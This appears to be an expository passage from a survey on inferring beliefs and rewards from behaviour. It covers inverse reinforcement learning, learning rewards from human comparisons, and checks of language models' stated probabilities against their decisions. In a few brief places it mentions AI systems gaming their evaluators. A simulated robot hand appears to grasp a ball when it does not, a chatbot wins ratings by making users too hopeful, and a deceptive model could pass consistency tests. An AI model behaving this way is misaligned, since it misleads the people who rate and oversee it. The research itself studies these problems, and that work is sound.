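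In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm. It finds which beliefs about the effects of actions make a person's choices most probable under the softmax rule, then uses those beliefs to infer the person's aims in new tasks.

A single task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs about the environment. If someone is always trying to reach the same square, an analyst can explain everything they do by supposing that they think every button leads there. But a person has the same beliefs whatever the task, so each new task adds observations and no new unknowns. With 10 situations and 4 actions, there are 360 beliefs to infer and each task provides 30 choice probabilities, so the analyst needs at least 12 tasks.

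Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated people moving around a grid of 49 squares. They scrambled the simulated people's beliefs about what the four direction buttons did, so that someone pressing "left" might really move down. The algorithm recovered these wrong beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks rose. In some tests, they also assumed that people expect each button to do something that one of the buttons really does, which cut the number of unknown values describing those beliefs from 9,408 to 588. This assumption helped when the scrambling was the same on every square, but had mixed effects when it varied between squares.

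They then used the recovered beliefs to infer rewards in the same grid. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the simulated people knew what the buttons did, got the rewards wrong, but the version with the recovered beliefs got them right. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. The simulated people chose exactly as the algorithm assumed, so the tests show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether real people meet those assumptions.

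Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. The algorithm's best explanation of how people played was that they thought the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added an assistant. Whenever a player pressed a button, it inferred where the player expected the craft to go and chose the thruster that would actually take it there.

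Each person played 45 games with the assistant and 45 without, in varying order. With it, they landed far more often and crashed far less, and the differences were much too large to be due to chance. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" was 2.75 without the assistant and 5.25 with it.

The assistant clearly helped, but this is weaker evidence that the algorithm had found the players' beliefs. Someone who knows the game's true speed but can't react fast enough may play just like someone who thinks it is slower. Reddy and colleagues say that people may know how things really work but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too hard. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and the study didn't compare it with an assistant that only slowed the craft down.

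The known reward is also an assumption, because the researchers supposed that players wanted what the game's scoring rewarded, which included flying slowly and upright. A player who enjoyed speed would have come in too fast, and the algorithm would have attributed this to a belief that the game ran slowly. Similarly, the beliefs researchers recovered from tennis servers depended on what they assumed the player was trying to win.

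Later researchers have tried to relax these assumptions. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues used a similar two-step approach to learn people's biases in general, not just their wrong beliefs, and reported significant practical difficulties. In 2021 Luca Viano and colleagues proposed an algorithm meant to be less sensitive to a wrong transition model.

### Watching in more than one environment

Once the café moves, Iris's choices depend differently on how much she values the café and the corridor, so the robot can use them to separate the two values. Let d be how much she values the left door's corridor and c how much she values the café. While the café is on the left, her log-odds of going left are d + c = 1. After it moves to the right, they are d − c. If the robot then observes log-odds of −0.6, d must be 0.2 and c must be 0.8.

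Rawat and Rust report that Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. Researchers can identify someone's rewards up to a constant by observing that person in two environments whose transition models differ enough. The difference has to be relevant, since a researcher would learn nothing about the café from moving the hotel's swimming pool.

But the researcher has to know what the person believes in both environments. If Iris doesn't notice the sign, she will keep going left with log-odds of 1, and the robot will conclude that she likes the corridor and doesn't care about the café. When beliefs are unknown, each new environment may add as many as 360 new beliefs to the table above but only 30 new observations. More environments identify a person's rewards if she understands them all, but otherwise they can make the problem worse.

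### Assuming that people know the environment

Researchers most often handle the 360 beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which lets them measure the transition model instead of inferring it. The assumption also makes it much easier to use several environments.

The assumption gives the wrong answer about Iris if she likes the café but thinks it is probably on the left. The robot knows that the café is on the right, so it will conclude that she values it at −1. Watching more guests like her will only make the robot more confident of this.

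The assumption that people understand their environment is more plausible for experienced people in familiar places. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting routes were 16% to 24% better on the researchers' overall measure of quality. Most drivers know roughly where a road goes, but one who avoids a quick road because she has never heard of it will look the same in the trip data as one who dislikes it.

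### Predictions that survive

A researcher who can't identify the rewards can still make some predictions. The table shows the chance that Iris takes the left door under each of the two explanations at the start of this section.

| What changes | She likes the café and thinks it is probably on the left | She dislikes the café and knows it is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 73% |
| A fee worth 1 for using the left door | 50% | 50% |
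| Better coffee makes the café worth 1 more | 82% | 50% |
| She learns where the café is | 12% | 73% |

The robot can predict the effect of the fee because the fee lowers the value of choosing the left door by the same known amount in both cases. The robot can't predict the effect of better coffee, because that depends on how likely she thinks she is to find the café behind each door.

The fee result extends to long chains of choices if the researcher knows the person's beliefs. Adding the same fee to two reward functions that differ only by shaping leaves them differing only by shaping, so they predict the same response. If the beliefs are unknown, the prediction can fail, because a fee further along the route matters only to people who expect to go that way. Many predictions depend on which of the possible reward functions is the true one, but Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi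 and colleagues that identifies important classes of predictions that don't.

Predictions about welfare are less secure than predictions about behaviour. Iris ends up in the café 27% of the time under both explanations, but closing it would leave her worse off by 0.54 on average if she likes it and better off by 0.27 on average if she dislikes it.

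## Learning rewards from a judge's comparisons of behaviour

The robot could also learn what Iris wants by showing her two short clips of a robot at work and asking which she prefers. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this method in 2017, and companies now use a version of it, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, to train language models. People can judge many tasks that they could not demonstrate; for example, someone who plays chess badly can still see who won.

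A learning program gives each clip a score that depends on unknown rewards. It assumes that the first clip's score minus the second's equals the log-odds of the judge picking the first, which is the softmax rule for two options. It then finds the rewards that make her picks most probable and trains the robot to earn them. The choice of what goes into the score matters a lot because a clip usually stops before the task is finished, so the judge has to guess what would come next.

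### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate this with a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Suppose it stands on the second of seven squares in a row, with the treasure on the seventh. Each step costs 1 until the robot is on the treasure, where waiting is free. The row ends in a wall on the left, but the judge, Joan, believes that it wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She compares two clips:

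- In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to square 1. Joan thinks it is now one step from the treasure.
- In clip B, it takes two steps right, to square 4. Joan thinks it is now three steps from the treasure.

Researchers have scored such clips in three ways. The *partial return* adds up the rewards inside the clip and ignores what comes next. The *cumulative advantage* adds up how far each step falls short of the best one available. Joan thinks the treasure was two steps away at the start, so by her estimate clip A wastes no steps and clip B wastes three. The *bootstrapped return* is the partial return plus the judge's own estimate of what will follow the clip.

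| Score | A, to Joan | B, to Joan | A, to a judge who knows about the wall | B, to that judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −2 | −5 | −7 | −5 |

Partial return favours A for everyone, so it can't explain why an informed judge would pick B. The other two scores predict that Joan picks A about 95% of the time and the informed judge picks B about 88% of the time. But a program infers different things from Joan's picks depending on which of these two scores it uses.

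A program that assumes partial return has to explain her preference by what happens inside the clips. If it already assigns a penalty of 1 to a step to the right, it will infer that the step to the left earns a reward of 1.

A program that assumes cumulative advantage also assumes that Joan knows the real row. Her picks imply that a robot on square 1 should push left again, but in the real row this leaves it where it is. The program must therefore assign a reward to the act of pushing against the wall, and the robot it trains will keep pushing.

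A program that assumes Joan judges by bootstrapped return can attribute her mistake to her expectations. It learns that each step has a reward of −1 and that she expects good outcomes after square 1. It can then discard her expectations, keep the learned rewards, and plan with a correct map, so the robot goes right.

### Separating the reward from the forecast

The program can separate Joan's rewards from her forecasts by using her comparisons of clips that end on the same square. Suppose she compares clip A with one in which the robot goes right, back, and then left to square 1. She expects the same things to happen after square 1 in both cases, so her forecasts cancel. She prefers clip A by 2, so each of the other clip's two extra steps lowers the reward by 1. The program can then return to clips A and B. She prefers clip A by 3, and 1 of that is because it is a step shorter. The other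 2 must be how much better she thinks it is to be on square 1 than on square 4.

Iris's choice between two clips can reveal what she values even when her beliefs are wrong, which demonstrations don't allow. When Iris chose a door, the robot saw only her choice, which depended on what she expected to find. When she compares clips, she sees what was behind each door. Suppose one clip shows a guest going through the right door, having coffee in the café and returning to the lobby, while the other shows a guest going through the left door, finding a storeroom and returning. Iris's pick reveals whether she likes the café, even if she had thought it was on the left.

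The clips must also vary enough. If none of them reached the treasure, the program would learn that each step carries a penalty of 1 but not that the penalty stops on square 7. Different starting points matter too, because of the reward shaping described in the previous section. Shaping adds the potential of the last square to a clip's score and subtracts the potential of the first. A change in the judge's forecast can cancel the added potential, but nothing can cancel the subtracted one, so comparisons between clips with different starts reveal the shaping.

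Marklund and Van Roy prove a general result from two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes how the judge ranks endless courses of behaviour, including gambles between them. The second is that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue, given some way for the robot to act and some transition model. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the imagined future that begins with the first. The imagined futures need not be realistic.

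Their Alignment Theorem then shows that at least one pair of a reward function and a forecast fits all the judge's comparisons, and that in every pair that fits, the reward function ranks endless courses of behaviour as she does. The pairs that fit therefore all agree about her goals, whereas many pairs of beliefs and values fit Savage's bets and disagree about both.

The second axiom requires the judge to believe that no clip permanently affects the robot's long-run behaviour, which excludes someone who thinks the robot could fall into a pit and never get out. The model also assumes that her forecast doesn't change while she watches. But if Joan saw the robot bump into the left wall, she would presumably stop believing in the wraparound. Marklund and Van Roy leave judges who learn from the clips to future work.

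The theorem also needs comparisons between clips of every length. Long clips are useful because one that spends 30% of its time on one square and 70% on another works like a lottery between them. If the judge follows the softmax rule, short clips are enough, because how often she picks each clip shows how strong her preferences are.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated judges. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed that a robot leaving one edge of the grid would reappear at the opposite edge. The program recovered the same reward function from both judges, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the forecasts mattered more, and faster when all the clips ended on the same square. The simulated judges chose exactly as the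 program assumed, so the test is little evidence of how well the method would work with people.

### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

The method depends on the judge scoring what happened in the clip. Suppose the robot pushes against the left wall once in one clip and three times in another. If Joan judges outcomes, she prefers the first clip because it wastes less time. But if she judges decisions, she has no preference, because she thinks every push was the right move. Any program that learns from her judgements of decisions will then conclude that pushing against the wall carries no penalty. The table shows whether a program given unlimited comparisons recovers the right goals.

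| What the judge scores | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards inside the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quality of the decisions | Only if her beliefs are right | Only if her beliefs are right | Only if her beliefs are right |
| Rewards plus her forecast | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is never a worse assumption than partial return, but it fails if judges have wrong beliefs and score decisions, as real people may. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that a decision-based score fitted people's comparisons in a grid world better than partial return did. If people judged by partial return, they would approve of buying a lottery ticket whenever the ticket happened to win.

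This doesn't show that people ignore outcomes. When every move has a certain result and the judge knows the rules, judging decisions gives the same picks between clips with the same start as judging outcomes plus a forecast, as it did for clips A and B. To tell the two ways of judging apart, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, added tunnels that sent a vehicle to a random place. They asked one group of ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but the wording significantly shifted picks towards the decision-based score.

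In a grid without tunnels, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people's judgments towards partial return, as intended. The groups were tiny, but the results suggest that the right score depends partly on how the researcher words the question. We can't draw conclusions about judges like Joan from these results, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the rules first and left the bootstrapped return to future work.

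In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tried to change real judges' beliefs. They showed some people a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. With 46 people in each group, those who saw the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who saw good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video.

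People who had seen the crash also wrote less favourably about the car's skills, which suggests that the video changed their beliefs. But a crash may also make people care more about safety, and the comparisons can't separate the two effects. A judge's mistake about the robot's abilities can be just as harmful as the mistake about the grid in the treasure example. A judge who overestimates a car's skill may prefer a short route beside a cliff, and a car trained to copy that decision may drive off the cliff.

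A newer method, *SP3O* (2026), makes weaker assumptions about the judge. It assumes that she considers what will happen after a clip ends, but she only needs to understand how the robot she is watching behaves, which she may learn from the clips themselves.

Mistaking a forecast for a goal can be harmful even when the mistake is small. A chess program may learn to value capturing the queen for its own sake because judges like clips in which this happens. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a simple example in which a reward function that only slightly confuses means with ends leads to very poor results by the person's true goals.

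### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge may not see everything that matters in a clip. In an early experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating the judge's approval as a response to what she believed the robot did, rather than to what it did.

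Suppose there are only two outcomes, a grasp worth g to the judge and a near miss worth h. She scores a video at 8, and the program knows that she thinks it 80% likely to show a grasp. Then

0.8g + 0.2h = 8

Many values of g and h fit, because adding 1 to g and subtracting 4 from h never changes her score. For example, g = 10 and h = 0 fit, and so do g = 5 and h = 20. Under the second pair, she would much rather the robot missed. Lang and Forré call the remaining differences between the possible answers the *ambiguity*.

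More videos that leave her 80% sure won't help the program find g and h. But if she thinks a video from another angle is only 40% likely to show a grasp, and scores it 4, then 0.4g + 0.6h = 4. The two equations give g = 10 and h = 0. The program can find these values even if she never sees clearly what happened, as long as her beliefs vary and the program knows them.

Lang and Forré generalise this from two outcomes to any number of *features*, which are the things a judge cares about. Their model of a judge's beliefs contains four parts:

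- a list of the features
- how strongly each feature is really present in each course of behaviour
- how strongly the judge believes each feature is present in what she sees
- any restrictions on how she might value the features

In the example, each video gave the program a row of beliefs, (0.8, 0.2) or (0.4, 0.6). In general, these rows form a matrix E, and the judge's scores are E times the vector R of her values. If E turns a change in R into zero, the change leaves every score the same. The ambiguity is the set of effects that such changes have on the true worth of behaviour. Lang and Forré call the model *complete* when every such change that the restrictions allow also leaves the true worth of all behaviour the same. This holds whenever the program can build the real features of any behaviour by adding and subtracting multiples of rows of E.

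They give the example of someone judging computer code, who cares whether it works and whether it has security flaws. Say working code is worth 3 to her and a flaw −5. She misses the flaw in one working program and gives it 3. If she never notices a flaw, her scores are consistent with any value for flaws, and the learner may even conclude that she likes them. If she spots a flaw in another working program and gives it −2, the learner can work out the −5. It can then correct the first program's score to −2, provided it knows she missed the flaw there.

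A restriction on the judge's values can replace a missing observation. Lang and Forré imagine learning which stories a child likes when the learner already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. The learner then needs only three stories to find how the child values four features.

The researcher has to supply the judge's beliefs, because this method doesn't infer them from her feedback in the way the bootstrapped model infers Joan's forecast. A wrong belief model would give wrong values. A model with a single feature called "goodness" is trivially right because it fits any feedback, but the researcher would already have to know the answer to specify how much goodness each behaviour contains. Lang and Forré also assume that the judge reports scores. Choices between pairs of behaviours determine those scores only up to a constant, which weakens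 the guarantee in practice.

They do show that the researcher needn't know the exact model, because a richer one also works if it can represent everything the true one can and is still complete. They suggest taking features from the internal workings of a capable language model, and imitating the judge's beliefs by prompting that model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They have not tested this, and they call imitating the judge's beliefs the most speculative part.

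Sometimes the learner sees too little. For example, a chatbot reads a user's words but has to infer the goals and beliefs behind them, using a model that may be wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. One part of this bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the part due to errors in the model does not.

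Another approach is to reduce how much the judge has to guess. People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it turned out, so a chatbot can get good ratings by making them too hopeful. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing the judge a simulated outcome of the advice before she rates it. She then has less to forecast, but an error in the simulation would distort her rating, just as her own mistake would have.

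## Language models: checking stated probabilities against decisions

A doctor can ask a language model how likely a patient is to have heart disease and also ask for a diagnosis. The two answers may not reflect the same belief. If the model says "30%", that number may have no connection to anything else it writes.

Scoring rules can't settle the matter, because they assume that the person answering wants the prize. An experimenter who offers a student $8 can rely on this, but nobody knows what a language model's utility for money is, or whether it has one, and a promise to pay it is hardly credible. A researcher can still tell the model in the prompt that a quadratic rule will score its answer, though this only adds another instruction. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such a prompt in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. The stated probabilities of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed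 about as much as they do when the question is repeated, while those of Llama 4 Scout typically changed by 22 percentage points, more than twice their usual variation.

Language models have one advantage over people as subjects. A researcher can ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, so neither answer affects the other. The researcher can also repeat both questions as often as necessary.

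### Two tests that need no utility

Yamin and colleagues use this to check a model's stated probabilities against its decisions. They first test whether the decision contains information about the illness that is missing from the stated probability.

Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 200 patients, and diagnoses heart disease in 80 of them. If 30% is the belief behind all 200 decisions, the model has inferred nothing about the illness that distinguishes the 80 patients from the other 120, so about the same share of each group should turn out to be ill. If 50% of the 80 are ill but only 20% of the 120, the decisions drew on information that the stated 30% left out.

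The researcher doesn't need to know the model's utility function to run this test. A model whose utility function penalizes missed illnesses more heavily will diagnose more of the 200 patients, but the penalty doesn't affect whether the patients it diagnoses are the ones who are ill. The stated 30% doesn't need to be accurate either. If 45% of the diagnosed patients and 45% of the undiagnosed patients are ill, the model's estimate is too low, but it still passes the test.

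The second test asks whether decisions shift consistently as the stated probability rises. If p is the probability of illness, the expected utility of an action a is

u(a, healthy) + p × d(a), where d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy).

A rise in p therefore helps most the actions with the highest d, and the model's choices should move towards them. The researcher doesn't know d but can search for values that fit. Suppose a model can diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer:

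| Stated probability | Diagnoses | Defers | Rules out | Average d if the three actions have d = 1, 0.5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.85 |

The average rises at each step, so these choices pass. If a model could only diagnose or rule out, and it diagnosed 20%, 60% and 30% of patients at the three levels, no values would fit its choices. Yamin and colleagues score a model by finding the values of d that make the smallest rise as large as possible. In the table, setting d for deferring to about 0.56 makes both rises 0.38.

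Both tests allow for noisy choices, including those that follow the softmax rule, and the first also allows for probability weighting. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both, some nearly rational decision-maker who truly held the stated beliefs would have produced the same data, so further tests of such data would add nothing.

### Four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on 200 cases in each of four settings. The heart disease cases came from hospital heart tracings, the diabetes cases from a US telephone survey, and the cases of fever and of crying in children from probability models that a paediatric expert built. The table gives the percentage improvement in predicting the true diagnosis when the model's decision is added to its stated probability. If the stated probability fully captured the model's belief, the improvement would be about zero.

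| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18 | 10 | 22 | 15 |
| Crying | 6 | 7 | −3 | 11 |
| Fever | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

A separate statistical test found some leftover information in all sixteen combinations. Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That description is fair on average but not for heart disease, where DeepSeek had the worst result of the four models.

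On the second test, nine of the sixteen combinations had a score clearly above zero. Six were too close to zero to judge, and Llama's decisions on fever clearly broke the rule. All four models scored close to zero on diabetes.

Those diabetes scores weaken the good results on the first test. A model that states random numbers and acts at random passes the first test because its decisions contain no information, and a model that defers for every patient also passes. The second test is meant to catch such cases by giving a score of zero to decisions that never vary with the stated probability. So the zeros in the diabetes row may mean that the stated probabilities summarised the models' beliefs well, or that the decisions hardly depended on beliefs.

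### What the tests assume

The tests allow utility to depend on the action and the diagnosis, but not on the description of the patient. Without this restriction, an analyst could explain any behaviour by giving each decision the model made a utility of 1 and every other decision 0, without assuming that the model has beliefs about illness. This would be like saying that Iris goes left for its own sake. Yamin and colleagues accept that no observation can distinguish a model with beliefs about the illness from one whose preferences happen to track it. They choose to call whatever predicts the illness a belief.

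The first test can fail an honest model. Suppose a model believes, and reports, that 30% of its young patients and 30% of its old patients are ill, when the true figures are 20% and 40%. It thinks a missed illness is worse in a young person, so it diagnoses young patients more readily. Its decisions then predict who is ill, because young patients are less likely to be ill, and it fails the test although it reported its belief correctly.

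A model that reports its beliefs wrongly can also pass. Suppose it always states half the probability it acts on. The patients for whom it states 20% are the same ones for whom it acts on 40%, and the order of the groups is unchanged, so neither test detects the error. Even a model that always stated the chance that the patient was *healthy* would pass, because the search for d would reverse the sign. The stated probabilities can correctly show which patients are alike and which are at opposite ends even when every stated probability is wrong. Both tests let utility vary with the state, so they can't tell 25% from 40%, which is the same ambiguity as between Ruth and Tom. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass their tests.

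Separate conversations create another problem, because a model may reach a different belief in each. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the stated 30% came from one piece of reasoning and the diagnosis from another, the diagnosis will contain information that the 30% doesn't, even when both answers are sincere.

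Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy measure of one hidden number. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case. The cases covered tests for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision under stated costs or betting odds. For the most capable models, the hidden number inferred from some answers predicted the others well, and adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was described as a bet, but the strongest hardly did. These results make it more plausible that a capable model's stated probability tracks something behind its decisions. They don't show whether the two match in level, because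 Smolin and Wilder used the stated probabilities to set the scale of the hidden number.

### From stated beliefs to values

Researchers who accept the stated probabilities can use them to work out a model's values. Suppose a model sends patients to an emergency department once it puts the chance of an emergency at 20% or more. At that point the two possible errors are equally bad:

0.2 × cost of a missed emergency = 0.8 × cost of an unnecessary visit

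so it treats a missed emergency as four times as costly. But if the model states 20% when it is acting on 50%, the costs are equal.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, applied this method to ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier evaluation. GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, ranked cases well by its stated probabilities. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly half, without more unnecessary visits. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the service's failures came largely from its priorities rather than its medical judgement. The evidence fits that conclusion, but it also fits a model that ranks cases well and underestimates the risk in every case, since such a model would also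 refer more patients after the same instruction. The service's priorities also don't fully explain its failures, because a cut-off on GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities would have caught more emergencies with the same rate of unnecessary visits.

Asking a model directly for its values works poorly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked the models what costs they used in the same four diagnosis settings. Those costs, combined with the stated probabilities, accounted for 24% to 58% of each model's decisions. Costs estimated from the decisions accounted for 61% to 82%, but the comparison favors the estimated costs because they were chosen to best fit those same decisions.

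In the same study, Yamin and colleagues ran the equivalent of an information experiment by giving the models the true probability of illness. This should have changed only the models' beliefs, but they deferred less, as if they had become more averse to deferring. The gains predicted from a change in beliefs alone had a slightly negative correlation with the actual gains. The exclusion restriction that Wiswall and Zafar needed for their students fails here, because information about the patient also changed the models' apparent preferences.

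Stating the costs of errors can also shift a model's beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models the cost of each error, so that each stated probability implied one correct action. When the models answered without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Adding only the costs also moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 points more than chance variation explains. Further training on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action it implied reduced both faults, but worked less well when the costs came in an unfamiliar form. The training rewards consistency, not accuracy, so a trained model can still act on inaccurate probabilities.

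### Reading beliefs from goals

A researcher who can set an AI agent's goals can infer its beliefs from its behaviour, without asking it to state probabilities. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual problem in inverse reinforcement learning. They take the agent's behaviour and goal as known and infer its transition model, which they call its *world model*.

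The method resembles a price list. Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes sticks, and its goal is for the door to open exactly r or exactly r + 1 times in nine pushes. Its first move commits it to one of these numbers. The larger number is more likely if the door opens with a probability above (r + 1)/10. A robot that acts on a probability of 72% will therefore choose seven openings over six, and seven over eight. These choices show that the probability it acts on is between 70% and 80%. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses goals of this form.

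Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that does well enough on long sequences of goals must have a model of its environment that can be recovered from its behaviour. If an agent handles sequences of 51 goals as well as possible, its behaviour gives the probability of an event with a 50% chance to within 10 percentage points. If the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by up to a fifth, the margin is about 11 points. The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results show which action is more likely to succeed, but not how likely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

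The theorem relies on the agent's competence for its accuracy, much as rational expectations relies on people's. Lu and colleagues prove that an imperfect agent of a standard kind can't be competent at every goal, so they certify its model one transition at a time. Outside the certified transitions, behaviour is no guide to the true environment, because an agent can succeed at its tasks with a completely wrong model of anything those tasks don't depend on.

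### Predicting an AI system in a new setting

An outsider can often only watch an AI system act. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what such an observer can predict about the system in a setting where nobody has seen it act. They assume that the observer knows the system's goal, and that the system knows the true effects of its actions in the setting where it was trained.

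In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and its goal is recovery. It has learned these results:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 40% | 1/2 | All |
| Poor blood pressure | 60% | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Now the hospital uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. B may not be the better treatment for them, although it looks like the obvious choice. The 60% who used to have poor blood pressure may differ in other ways, such as how well they look after themselves, and nobody has seen how they respond to treatment once the drug has improved their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the table exactly. In one, 80% of patients on the second drug recover with B and 20% with A. In the other, 40% recover with B and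 80% with A. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it uses, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will pick.

The record still limits the recovery rates the AI can expect. With B, the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure all recover, and the other 60% might all recover or none, so the AI must expect a recovery rate between 40% and 100%. With A, it must expect between 20% and 80%. So in the AI's view, B's advantage is between −40 and +80 percentage points. If 80% of patients already had good blood pressure, and a quarter of them recovered with A and all of them with B, the ranges would be 20% to 40% for A and 80% to 100% for B. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose A.

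Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about its training setting may be modestly wrong, B's advantage lies between −55 and +88 points. The AI may also have learned to pursue something that only resembles recovery. If this substitute is present in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover, the range is −64 to +82. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to recovery, the range is −100 to +100, as it is when the AI learns that the setting has changed and the observer doesn't know how.

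Observing the AI in more settings narrows the range, provided the AI also knows the true effects of its actions there. Even then, its behaviour doesn't reveal some of its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues define a fair decision as one whose expected result would be the same if the patient had belonged to another group, such as the other sex. Whether the AI believes its decisions are fair depends on what it thinks would have happened to the same patients if they had belonged to the other group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour in its training setting is always compatible with it believing that its decisions are fair.
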